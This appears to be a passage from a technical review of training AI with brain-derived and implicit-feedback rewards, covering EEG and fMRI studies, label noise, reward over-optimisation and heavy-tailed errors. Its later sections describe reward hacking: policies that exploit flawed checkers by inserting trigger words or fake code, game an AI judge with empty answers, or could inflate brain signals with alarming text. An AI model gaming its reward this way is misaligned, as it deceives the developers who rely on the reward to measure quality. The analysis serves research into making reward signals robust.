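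They have not yet trained an agent on these signals. The five-to-seven-second delay in the fNIRS response would make that harder, because a lander can crash before the response to its first mistake arrives.

### Predicting a driver's brain response

Developers can avoid recording brain activity while an AI trains by first teaching a network to predict the brain's response. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* used EEG to measure how the brains of 20 people responded to sudden changes on the road as they drove in a simulator. A network then learned to estimate the strength of the response from images of the scene. The researchers added these estimates to the reward of a program learning to drive in the CARLA driving simulator, and the program became better at avoiding collisions.

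Once the network is trained, nobody has to wear an EEG cap. Its output can also be less noisy than the recordings it learned from, because it averages over many similar scenes. But that output depends only on the image. If the strongest responses came when something appeared suddenly in front of the car, the network may have become a hazard detector, which a developer could build more cheaply by labelling hazards in the images. Training the same driving program with an ordinary hazard detector would show whether the EEG added anything else. The paper acknowledges that the network is specific to the driving scenario it was trained on.

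Eye and muscle activity are hard to rule out as sources of the signal, because a driver who sees an obstacle looks at it, brakes and steers, all during the brain response. The study also recorded gaze and use of the controls, so the researchers have the data to separate these effects. Neither the abstract nor the conclusion mentions testing the same drivers on another day.

### EEG from people reading film reviews

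Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, trained a language model on preference labels computed partly from EEG. They used an existing dataset in which 12 people read 400 sentences from film reviews and judged whether each was positive, negative or neutral. Using the sentences' published sentiment labels, the researchers paired each positive sentence with neutral and negative ones and treated the positive one as preferred, so these preferences did not depend on what the 12 readers liked.

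The decoder was a language model, Llama 3 8B, modified to score each sentence. It received the sentence's words and, for each word, 840 EEG measurements taken while the reader's eyes rested on that word. The researchers tested the decoder on sentences that were not in its training data.

| Input | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random numbers | 75.4% |

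A version of the decoder based on a model already trained to follow instructions gained less from the EEG, rising from 79.1% to 81.6%. Adding 840 random numbers in place of the EEG made the decoder worse, so the real EEG must have contained enough information to more than offset the harm from adding that many inputs. The most relevant comparison is still with text alone, which the decoder with EEG beat by 3.6 percentage points. Most of the information in these brain-derived labels came from a language model reading the sentence.

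Eye movements could account for the gain. The eyes produce a voltage each time they jump to a new word, and people may linger on strongly worded phrases. The dataset includes simultaneous eye-tracking recordings, so the researchers could give the decoder those instead of the EEG and see whether accuracy falls. They tested the decoder only on new sentences, not on a reader's recordings from a different day.

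The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model, to train GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. It compared three versions trained on the same 506 pairs, one with labels from text and EEG, one with labels from text alone, and one with labels from people's sentiment ratings. Another language model judged which outputs were more positive. The EEG version did about as well as the other two, or slightly better.

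This result would be likely even if the EEG added nothing. All three sets of labels mostly favour the positive sentence, and wrong labels on a fifth of the pairs would weaken that preference without reversing it. A model trained on the labels from text and random numbers might have done equally well, but Harada and Oseki did not report training one. The goal was also very simple. Given the start of a review that asked whether anyone really needed a 77-minute film, the trained model answered "Absolutely!" and praised the film. The researchers caution that EEG feedback may not work for more complex tasks.

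### Satisfaction with generated images

Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring what participants thought. In sessions of about an hour and a half, ten participants each judged 130 AI-generated images as satisfactory or unsatisfactory for a given prompt. The best decoder, pre-trained on large collections of other EEG recordings, correctly identified their judgments 80.7% of the time. A support vector machine, a much simpler method, reached 77.9%.

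These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers dropped trials with inconsistent verdicts, which removed many of the closest calls. They also balanced the two verdicts and did not test anyone on another day. If all ten people saw the same images, and the decoder was tested on images already in its training data from other people, it could have identified an image from the visual response and output the usual verdict. Smith and colleagues' decoders at first made the same kind of mistake with snacks. Excluding every test image from the training data would prevent it.

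The researchers took care to rule out finger movements. The EEG they analysed stopped just before the button press, and the decoder was most accurate one to two seconds before it. Removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas lowered accuracy less than removing those over any other region. Eye movements are a more likely problem, because people may stare at a flaw once they notice it but keep looking around if they find none. Removing the frontal electrodes, which are nearest the eyes, lowered accuracy the most, though only to 75.9%. The researchers see this as a sign of evaluation in the frontal lobes, but eye movements or frowning would produce the same pattern.

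In the second part of the study, the decoder's output determined when to stop improving an image. If it detected dissatisfaction, a separate AI model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the image generator made a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, people were satisfied with 65% of the first images and 92% of the final ones. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator, the share rose from 3% to 28%.

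The EEG could have produced some of this gain just by rejecting bad images. Suppose 65% of a generator's images are satisfactory, and a decoder that is right 80% of the time decides which to keep. Then 52% of all images are good and accepted, and 7% are bad and accepted, so 88% of the accepted images are good even if rewriting the prompt makes no difference. Rewriting could also work without the EEG, since a model that can count the ice cubes in a picture can detect a missing one without a brain recording. Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones, so their results cannot separate these explanations. To separate them, they could have the AI model rewrite the same number of prompts at random times, and compare the EEG with an ordinary button.

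### EEG alongside a trained reward model

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) tests EEG data on the task that reward models perform. Twenty-one people compared pairs of AI answers to questions about images while researchers recorded their EEG. The recordings contained some information about preference, and they matched human labels better than labels generated by AI. When the researchers combined the EEG with existing reward models, real EEG gave better results than random noise, but the combination did not outperform the reward models alone.

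This looks like a weaker version of the film-review result. Real EEG did better than noise in both studies, but it improved on a model given the text only in the film-review study. The EEG may have mostly duplicated information the reward model already had, such as that an answer contained an obvious mistake. Or it may have added new information, but too little to outweigh its noise. More recordings would help only in the second case.

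The abstract does not mention a second recording day or a control for eye movements. Eye tracking would be an important control because people look back and forth between two answers when they compare them.

### Mouse and eye tracking

Mouse movements and gaze, which people produce without trying, are also a cheaper alternative to brain recordings. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers and estimated their gaze from webcams while the workers asked AI models questions and compared the answers. The workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to read more of them.

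These preferences were hard to predict from the text. Reward models that read only the questions and answers were right about 55% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, given no examples, was right 53% of the time. The researchers used each of several sources of labels to train eight small language models with DPO or a variant of it, and had another model score the results out of ten. The table shows the average improvement in that score.

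| Source of labels | Accuracy | Improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 55% | 0.12 |
| Eye tracking, without the mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without eye tracking | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and eye tracking | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

The accuracies for mouse and eye tracking are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using the data they later tested on. With all the features, mouse and eye tracking together reached 61% accuracy. Mouse tracking was most informative for long answers, which people had to scroll through.

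The last column is puzzling because the most accurate labels did not produce the best models. The workers' own stated preferences, which the other labels were meant to predict, did worse than predictions based on mouse data. Different training methods may partly explain this. Only the predicted labels came with a confidence level, which allowed the training to give more weight to the clearest ones. Each improvement also has a standard error of about 0.05. Experiments of this size are a poor way to rank sources of labels, which is a reason not to read much into the equal performance of EEG and human labels in the film-review study.

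Chang and colleagues split their data by question, not by day, so they also did not test whether the signal lasts. Muscle and eye movements are not a confound here because the study set out to measure them. The results provide a baseline for EEG. A mouse costs nothing extra, and millions of people already use one while reading AI answers, so an EEG study of reading should show that EEG improves on a mouse and a webcam. None of the studies above made that comparison.

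### Adding a brain signal to the reward

Donoso proposes a general method, "reinforcement learning from human brain" (RLHB). Annotators would rate answers as they do now while researchers recorded their brains, and developers would then train the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) + α · B(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first and last terms are the same as in ordinary training on human feedback. The new term, B, is a value signal from a region such as the ventral striatum or vmPFC, and α sets its weight. Donoso suggests other uses for brain data, such as giving less weight to ratings a person was unsure of.

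A poorly chosen α can make the combined reward less accurate than r alone. Suppose that r and the brain signal B both estimate an answer's quality without bias, with independent errors, and that the error variance is 1 for r and 9 for B. With equal weights (α = 1), their average has an error variance of 2.5. The best weight, α = 1/9, lowers the error variance to 0.9. To find it, a developer needs a separate measure of quality. Stated choices are the obvious candidate, but noise in those choices limits how accurate B can appear.

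Nobody reads the answers that the policy writes in the final stage of training, so there is no brain response to record. Donoso therefore allows B to come from a network that predicts the brain's response, as in the driving study. The reward is then the sum of the outputs of two networks given the same text. B can add information about quality only if the recordings its network was trained on contained some that the ratings did not.

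Developers could also avoid making new recordings by starting with an existing network that predicts brain responses to text, images and sound, and Donoso cites a recent example. But these networks learned from whatever participants did in the scanner, which Donoso notes may not have included the kinds of valuation that RLHB needs. A network trained on people listening to stories, for instance, might predict the brain's response to hearing a sentence quite well but barely predict its response to liking the sentence.

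### Can the noise be managed?

Donoso accepts that brain recordings are noisy but thinks the problem can be overcome. Other researchers have improved AI models with data from as few as six or eight people. They reduced the noise by selecting the best samples or electrodes and by filtering the signal.

The two studies with six and eight people used brain data to improve models of language and sound. Researchers can usually tell whether brain data have helped such models by checking an independent standard, such as whether the model interprets a sentence correctly. For preferences, the only such standard is what people say and do. Donoso describes research on the brain's higher-level valuation signals as limited and presents RLHB as a framework for experiments, without claiming to show that it works.

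Dropping noisy samples can also harm the decoder. If the noisiest recordings come from the closest comparisons, the decoder learns mainly from easy cases. This matters late in policy training, when the policy's answers resemble one another and the reward has to separate close cases. Selecting electrodes, like selecting analysis pipelines, can favor those that match well only by chance.

A predictive network reduces random noise by averaging over many recordings. The number of recordings it needs depends on item reliability. If a measurement has an item reliability of r, its error variance is (1 − r)/r times the true variance. That ratio is 0.43 for a button press with a reliability of 0.7 and 9 for a brain signal with a reliability of 0.1, so it would take 21 brain recordings to match the information in one button press.

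To reduce the cost, Donoso proposes adding EEG to rating sessions that would take place anyway, so that developers pay only for the extra equipment and preparation. But this produces one recording per rating, not 21. With the reliabilities above, recording EEG for 100 ratings would improve the labels about as much as collecting five more ratings, so at a dollar per rating, each recording would be worth about five cents.

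EEG recordings would be worth much more if the best published accuracy held up on new images and on another day. If a decoder matched people's settled verdicts under those conditions as often as Zhang and colleagues' decoder matched stated verdicts within one session, its item reliability would be about 0.67, and each recording would be worth nearly nine-tenths of a button press. This estimate also assumes that errors in the EEG and the rating are independent. When an annotator misreads an answer, the brain response and the button press will probably both be wrong, and it would be better to buy a second rating from someone else.

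## What happens when a policy is optimised against a noisy reward

A developer can compensate for random errors in brain-derived labels by collecting more recordings, but this doesn't remove systematic errors, which a policy can learn to exploit.

### The price of random errors

Suppose each label is right with probability p, whichever pair it belongs to. Score a label +1 if it favours answer A and −1 if it favours answer B. Random flips multiply the average score by 2p − 1, because the wrong labels cancel some of the right ones. The noise in an average of n labels shrinks as 1/√n and, for close pairs, hardly depends on p. To keep the same ratio of signal to noise, the number of labels has to grow as

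labels needed ∝ 1 / (2p − 1)²

The factor 2p − 1 also appears in reinforcement learning. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that random errors scale the training signal by 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, which is 2p − 1 when the two rates are equal.

A developer therefore needs 25 times as many labels when they are 60% accurate as when they are perfect. The factor is 4 at 75% accuracy and about 1.6 at 90%.

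The cost in money depends partly on how many error-free labels a reward model needs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 error-free comparisons did little better than chance. The table shows what it would take to match 2,000 such comparisons with fMRI, assuming 20 seconds for each of the two answers in a comparison and Marek and colleagues' figure of $1,000 an hour for MRI.

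| Label accuracy | Labels needed | Hours of recording | Scanner cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,125 | 35 | $35,000 |
| 75% | 8,000 | 89 | $89,000 |
| 61% | about 41,000 | 459 | $459,000 |
| 60% | 50,000 | 556 | $556,000 |
| 56% | about 139,000 | 1,543 | $1.5 million |

Smith and colleagues' snack decoders averaged 61% accuracy, and the prefrontal responses in Levy and colleagues' experiment predicted 56% of choices. Both figures relied on several viewings of each item, so the real costs would be higher. An annotator who repeats 75% of their choices, and so is right about 82% of the time, would provide the same information in about 4,900 button presses, which would cost $4,900 at a dollar each.

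EEG takes as many hours as fMRI for the same accuracy, but without the cost of a scanner. If the annotator's time costs a dollar per comparison, collecting enough labels at 60% accuracy would cost $50,000, plus equipment and preparation. If Zhang and colleagues' accuracy of about 81% for generated images held up on new material and on other days, about 5,300 labels and 59 hours would be enough.

### Errors on close pairs

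The formula assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair, which is rarely true. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset of human preferences, are noisy.

Average label accuracy can be misleading. Suppose labels are right 95% of the time on easy pairs and 55% of the time on close ones, with equal numbers of each. The average is 75%, which suggests that the developer needs four times as many labels as if they were perfect. The easy pairs need only 1.2 times as many, but the close pairs need 100 times as many. A developer who relied on the average would get a reward model that can separate bad answers from good ones but cannot rank two good ones. This weakness would show up late in training, when most of the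 policy's answers are good.

Mistakes on close pairs do less harm when they are as frequent as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested this kind of noise, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. The large model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. In the noisy version, labels were drawn using Bradley–Terry probabilities, so 33.6% of them favoured the worse answer. With or without noise, the highest true reward reached grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

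Such slow growth makes random noise less harmful than one would expect from the label counts. If the gain were proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, then cutting 300,000 effective comparisons to 12,000 would lower the peak by only about 14%. (The fitted curves also include a constant, so the true loss could be larger.) But in Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL divergence a developer can safely allow also grows only with log M. A 25-fold loss of information lowers that limit by about 3.2, so a developer with noisier labels should stop training sooner.

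### Experiments with injected errors

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped between 0 and 50% of the preference labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models of different sizes on the results. The preferred answer's average scoring lead over the rejected one halved with 16% of labels swapped in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. Accuracy was much less affected. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and was still above 61% with 30% swapped.

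Wu then used the models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half of the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores from the model trained on the swapped labels rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving. The correlation between an answer's score and its length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. A developer with very noisy brain-derived labels might therefore end up rewarding answers for being long.

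In a further test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping the labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. This is surprising, because a wrong label on a clear pair produces a much larger loss. Swapping every targeted close pair is also harsher than ordinary noise, since even a decoder guessing at random on close pairs would label about half of them correctly.

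*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a milder effect. Replacing half of the training labels with random ones, so that about a quarter were wrong, lowered a reward model's average accuracy on the RewardBench test from 84.3% to 75.7%. With all labels random, accuracy was 53.2%.

Other researchers have put the errors into the reward itself, usually in mathematics or programming, where the right answer is known. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the reward inverted for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with no errors. Another model's training collapsed at an error rate of 30%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theoretical threshold. Bad answers disappear during training if the checker accepts good answers more often than bad ones, and become dominant if it accepts bad ones more often. A brain signal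 could be on the wrong side of that threshold, as it may have been for three people in Levy and colleagues' experiment.

A reward that is right on average can still produce bad results on some tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models using weak software tests that still distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones overall. The models' errors did not increase, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on certain tasks. Similarly, a decoder could be accurate overall but give higher scores to worse answers on, say, medical questions.

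Some models improve even when their rewards are random, so improvement does not prove that a reward is informative. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) analyses why this happens, which it tends to do with models that already answer most training questions correctly. Laboratories that train systems on brain signals therefore need to compare their results with those from random rewards.

### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

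Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the effects of random and systematic errors in the reward. They trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced controlled errors into the program that checked the answers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

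Wrongly accepting answers was worse. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin their answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When the word was "python", they learned to write imitation computer code with an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The collapse could happen even if the checker made very few such errors at first, so measuring its error rate before training would not have revealed the danger.

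*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) likewise found that, at equal error rates, errors that depend on the policy's behaviour do more harm than independent errors, and rewards that are too high do more harm than rewards that are too low. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that giving mediocre outputs too little reward can even speed up training by steering the policy away from them.

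When a decoder of error-related potentials misses an error, the policy is rewarded for making it. If people's brains respond weakly to subtle mistakes, a policy could learn to make its mistakes subtle. A developer should therefore set the decoder to report too many errors rather than too few. The experiments on arithmetic suggest that false alarms would mostly slow training.

### Over-optimisation

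The standard experiments on over-optimisation date from 2022 and used models of the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues treated a reward model with six billion parameters as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by choosing the best of n answers. The true reward rose and then fell while the measured reward kept rising. For best-of-n, the true gain followed

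true gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it has all gone. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces d inside the bracket, so the decline is more gradual. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the true reward at a given distance.

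The labels in these experiments contained no errors, since they always marked the answer the large model scored higher as the better one. Perfectly repeatable labels therefore do not prevent over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what noise does by itself. If the measured reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

expected true gain = measured gain × V(true) / (V(true) + V(noise))

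The fraction is the reliability of the score. If a developer recorded a person's response to many answers and kept the one with the largest response, an item reliability of 0.1 would mean that a ten-point lead in the recording reflected, on average, a one-point lead in value. Choosing answers this way is inefficient, but the true value still rises with the measured one. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual fall in true value to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

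Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve for methods that learn directly from preference pairs. Harada and Oseki used a method of this kind with their EEG labels, so skipping the reward model would not have protected them from over-optimisation in a longer training run.

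### Rare, very large errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that how well a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward depends on how common extreme errors are. If errors are independent of true quality and very large ones are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common, a policy can get a huge reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy while being no better than it.

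Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. A policy that produces such an error once in 100 outputs gains at least ten points of reward on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 from the original policy. A policy that instead produces an error above a million once in 100,000 outputs also gains at least ten points, with a divergence of about 0.00015. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, gaining ten points from errors alone would require a divergence of at least 50.

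The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had scores that looked mostly light-tailed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created heavy tails by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This preserves the order of every pair, so the model's accuracy does not change. Under a KL penalty, quality as judged by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Quality was much steadier under a Rényi penalty, which penalises large increases in any one output's probability more heavily.

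Raw brain recordings may well have heavy tails, since a clenched jaw or a sudden head movement can produce a signal many times larger than any response to value. A reward model trained on many recordings will mostly average out these artefacts if they are unrelated to the answer. But if certain answers cause them, for example when a shocking sentence makes readers flinch, the policy can exploit them. Keeping only the sign of each comparison, or converting the recording into a probability, limits any one recording's influence. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case.

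### Why accuracy is not enough

A language model can improve slowly even when its reward model orders every pair of answers correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, took a perfectly accurate reward and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. A language model trained on it improved more slowly than models trained on rewards that correctly ordered only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The optimiser relies on differences between scores, so improvement is slow when the probable answers all score about the same. Across seven rewards, the increase in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

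The result concerns speed, but Razin and colleagues also found that with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may eventually fall. Random errors in brain-derived labels do further harm because they pull a reward model's scores closer together. Rescaling the scores restores their spread but also enlarges their errors.

Reward accuracy should also be measured on the policy's current answers. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models, trained only on answers from other models, ranked those answers correctly 76% of the time but the policy's own answers only 59% of the time. Brain recordings of people reading an older policy's outputs could therefore seem much more useful for training the current policy than they are.

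### How a policy could exploit a value signal

The ventral striatum and vmPFC respond to several things besides value, and a policy can change most of them through the text it writes. According to Donoso, these include novelty and confidence. A demanding task also tends to lower activity in the value regions. Bartra and colleagues and Smith and colleagues warn that salience, attention and arousal can be mistaken for value in a brain recording.

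A policy rewarded for these signals could learn to write answers that are odd, alarming, one-sided or undemanding, because each of these traits would raise the signal for reasons unrelated to quality. Since the striatum's response depends on expectation, a policy could also make a good answer score higher in a long conversation by giving a poor one first. These are predictions, because laboratories have so far trained only small systems on brain signals, nearly always with another source of reward.

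*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a formula for how training amplifies such a confound. It splits the reward into true quality q and a spurious part s. The trained policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by

exp((αq + (1 − α)s) / λ)

where α is the share of quality in the reward, and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. Take a reward that is 80% quality, with λ at 0.05. An answer that is better by 0.1 becomes five times as likely relative to its rival. If the rival is more alarming by 0.5, its relative probability grows 7.4-fold, so the worse answer gains ground. If λ falls to 0.02, the better answer's advantage grows to 55-fold and the alarming one's to 148-fold.

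Passive signals have a related bias. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, studied signals such as whether a user copies an answer. People copy useful facts but seldom copy a line of conversation, however much they like it, so the signal depends on both preference and how readily an answer prompts copying. Similarly, a calm explanation probably evokes a weaker brain response than an anecdote that the reader values equally. Wang and colleagues correct for the bias by estimating both factors, but they tested this on simulated signals with known true preferences.

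### When reliability makes things worse

High reliability can make a signal more dangerous if it measures the wrong thing. For example, suppose two signals both contain quality with a variance of 1. The noisy signal adds random error with a variance of 9. The clean signal adds arousal, which is unrelated to quality, with a variance of 4, and random error with a variance of 1.

| | Noisy signal | Clean signal |
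|---|---|---|
| Item reliability | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Agreement with a repeat | 53% | 81% |
| Better answer chosen, one recording | 60% | 63% |
| Better answer chosen, average of ten | 76% | 65% |
| Better answer chosen, unlimited recordings | 100% | 65% |

A developer who compared repeat recordings would choose the clean signal, even though arousal accounts for four fifths of the variation in its scores once a reward model has averaged out the random error. Raising the score by five points would add one point of quality and four of arousal. If a little arousal does no harm but a lot makes answers worse, true quality will rise at first and then fall, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The noisy signal would need many more recordings, but its errors would not push the policy in a consistent direction.

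### Exploiting the network instead of the brain

During training, the brain term in the reward is a network's prediction of the reader's brain response. A policy can therefore find answers that the network scores highly but that wouldn't excite readers, as well as answers that excite readers without being good.

Policies can learn to exploit the errors of ordinary reward models. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe an attack in which a policy searches for strings of tokens that a reward model overrates. These strings may be nonsense and still score very well. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained against a language-model judge learned to answer with little more than "Thought Process:", and such answers made up 94% of its outputs. A network that predicts vmPFC activity would have no special protection against this kind of exploitation. It would also have learned from fewer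 and noisier examples than most reward models, and the high cost of new recordings would make its mistakes harder to find.

### Possible remedies

The simplest precaution is to give the brain signal a small weight, as the RLHB objective allows. If the signal B always lies between 0 and 1 and has weight α, the policy that maximises the combined objective scores at most α below the best possible score on the rest of the objective. The same limit applies to any benefit from B. However small its weight, B still determines which answer is preferred when two answers score the same on everything else. A small weight also gives little protection against heavy tails, because an enormous error can still be enormous after it is multiplied by that weight, so the developer must bound the signal as well.

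It is safer to use people's stated choices to decide which answer each label favours, and the brain signal only to weight the label. Exciting readers then doesn't directly raise the policy's reward, because no reward depends directly on their brain response. The vmPFC's sensitivity to confidence would become an advantage. Suppose half of an annotator's labels are 95% accurate and half, made while distracted, are 55% accurate. Weighting each label by 2p − 1, where p is its probability of being correct, would make the set worth about 1.6 times as many labels as weighting them equally. This works if inattention causes the errors. If the errors arise because the two answers are close, the weighting discards the little information there is about those pairs. It also gives extra weight to biases that people hold confidently.

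Brain recordings might reveal some mistakes that annotators do not report. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then secretly showed them the rejected answer as their own choice. They failed to object 91% of the time, although some later described the swap in a questionnaire. Wu cites research on pupil size suggesting that people sometimes notice such swaps without saying so. But a camera can measure pupils, and response times are free to collect, so a brain recording would have to detect these mistakes better than either.

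A developer can limit the effect of one network's errors by training an ensemble of several networks to predict the brain response, then using the lowest prediction or subtracting a penalty where they disagree. An answer that one network overrates then gets little reward unless the others overrate it too. Ensembles don't correct for arousal or novelty, because all the networks would learn these from the same recordings. Earlier research that Aouad and colleagues cite found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. One likely reason is that the networks share errors. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI judges made such similar mistakes that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

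Fresh recordings during training would narrow the gap between the network's predictions and people's brain responses, because people would read the policy's current answers and the network could be retrained on the results. The recordings would also show whether readers had grown used to a style that once seemed novel. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same amount of optimisation over k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β·d·log(k) to the final true reward. Going from one round to four therefore adds as much as going from four to 16. At 61% accuracy, matching even 2,000 perfect comparisons would cost about $459,000 per round, or $1.8 million for four rounds and $7.3 million for 16. If readers really do respond more strongly to alarming answers, those answers will still score well on the new recordings. Detecting that problem would require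 a measure from outside the scanner, such as which answers people choose after time to think.
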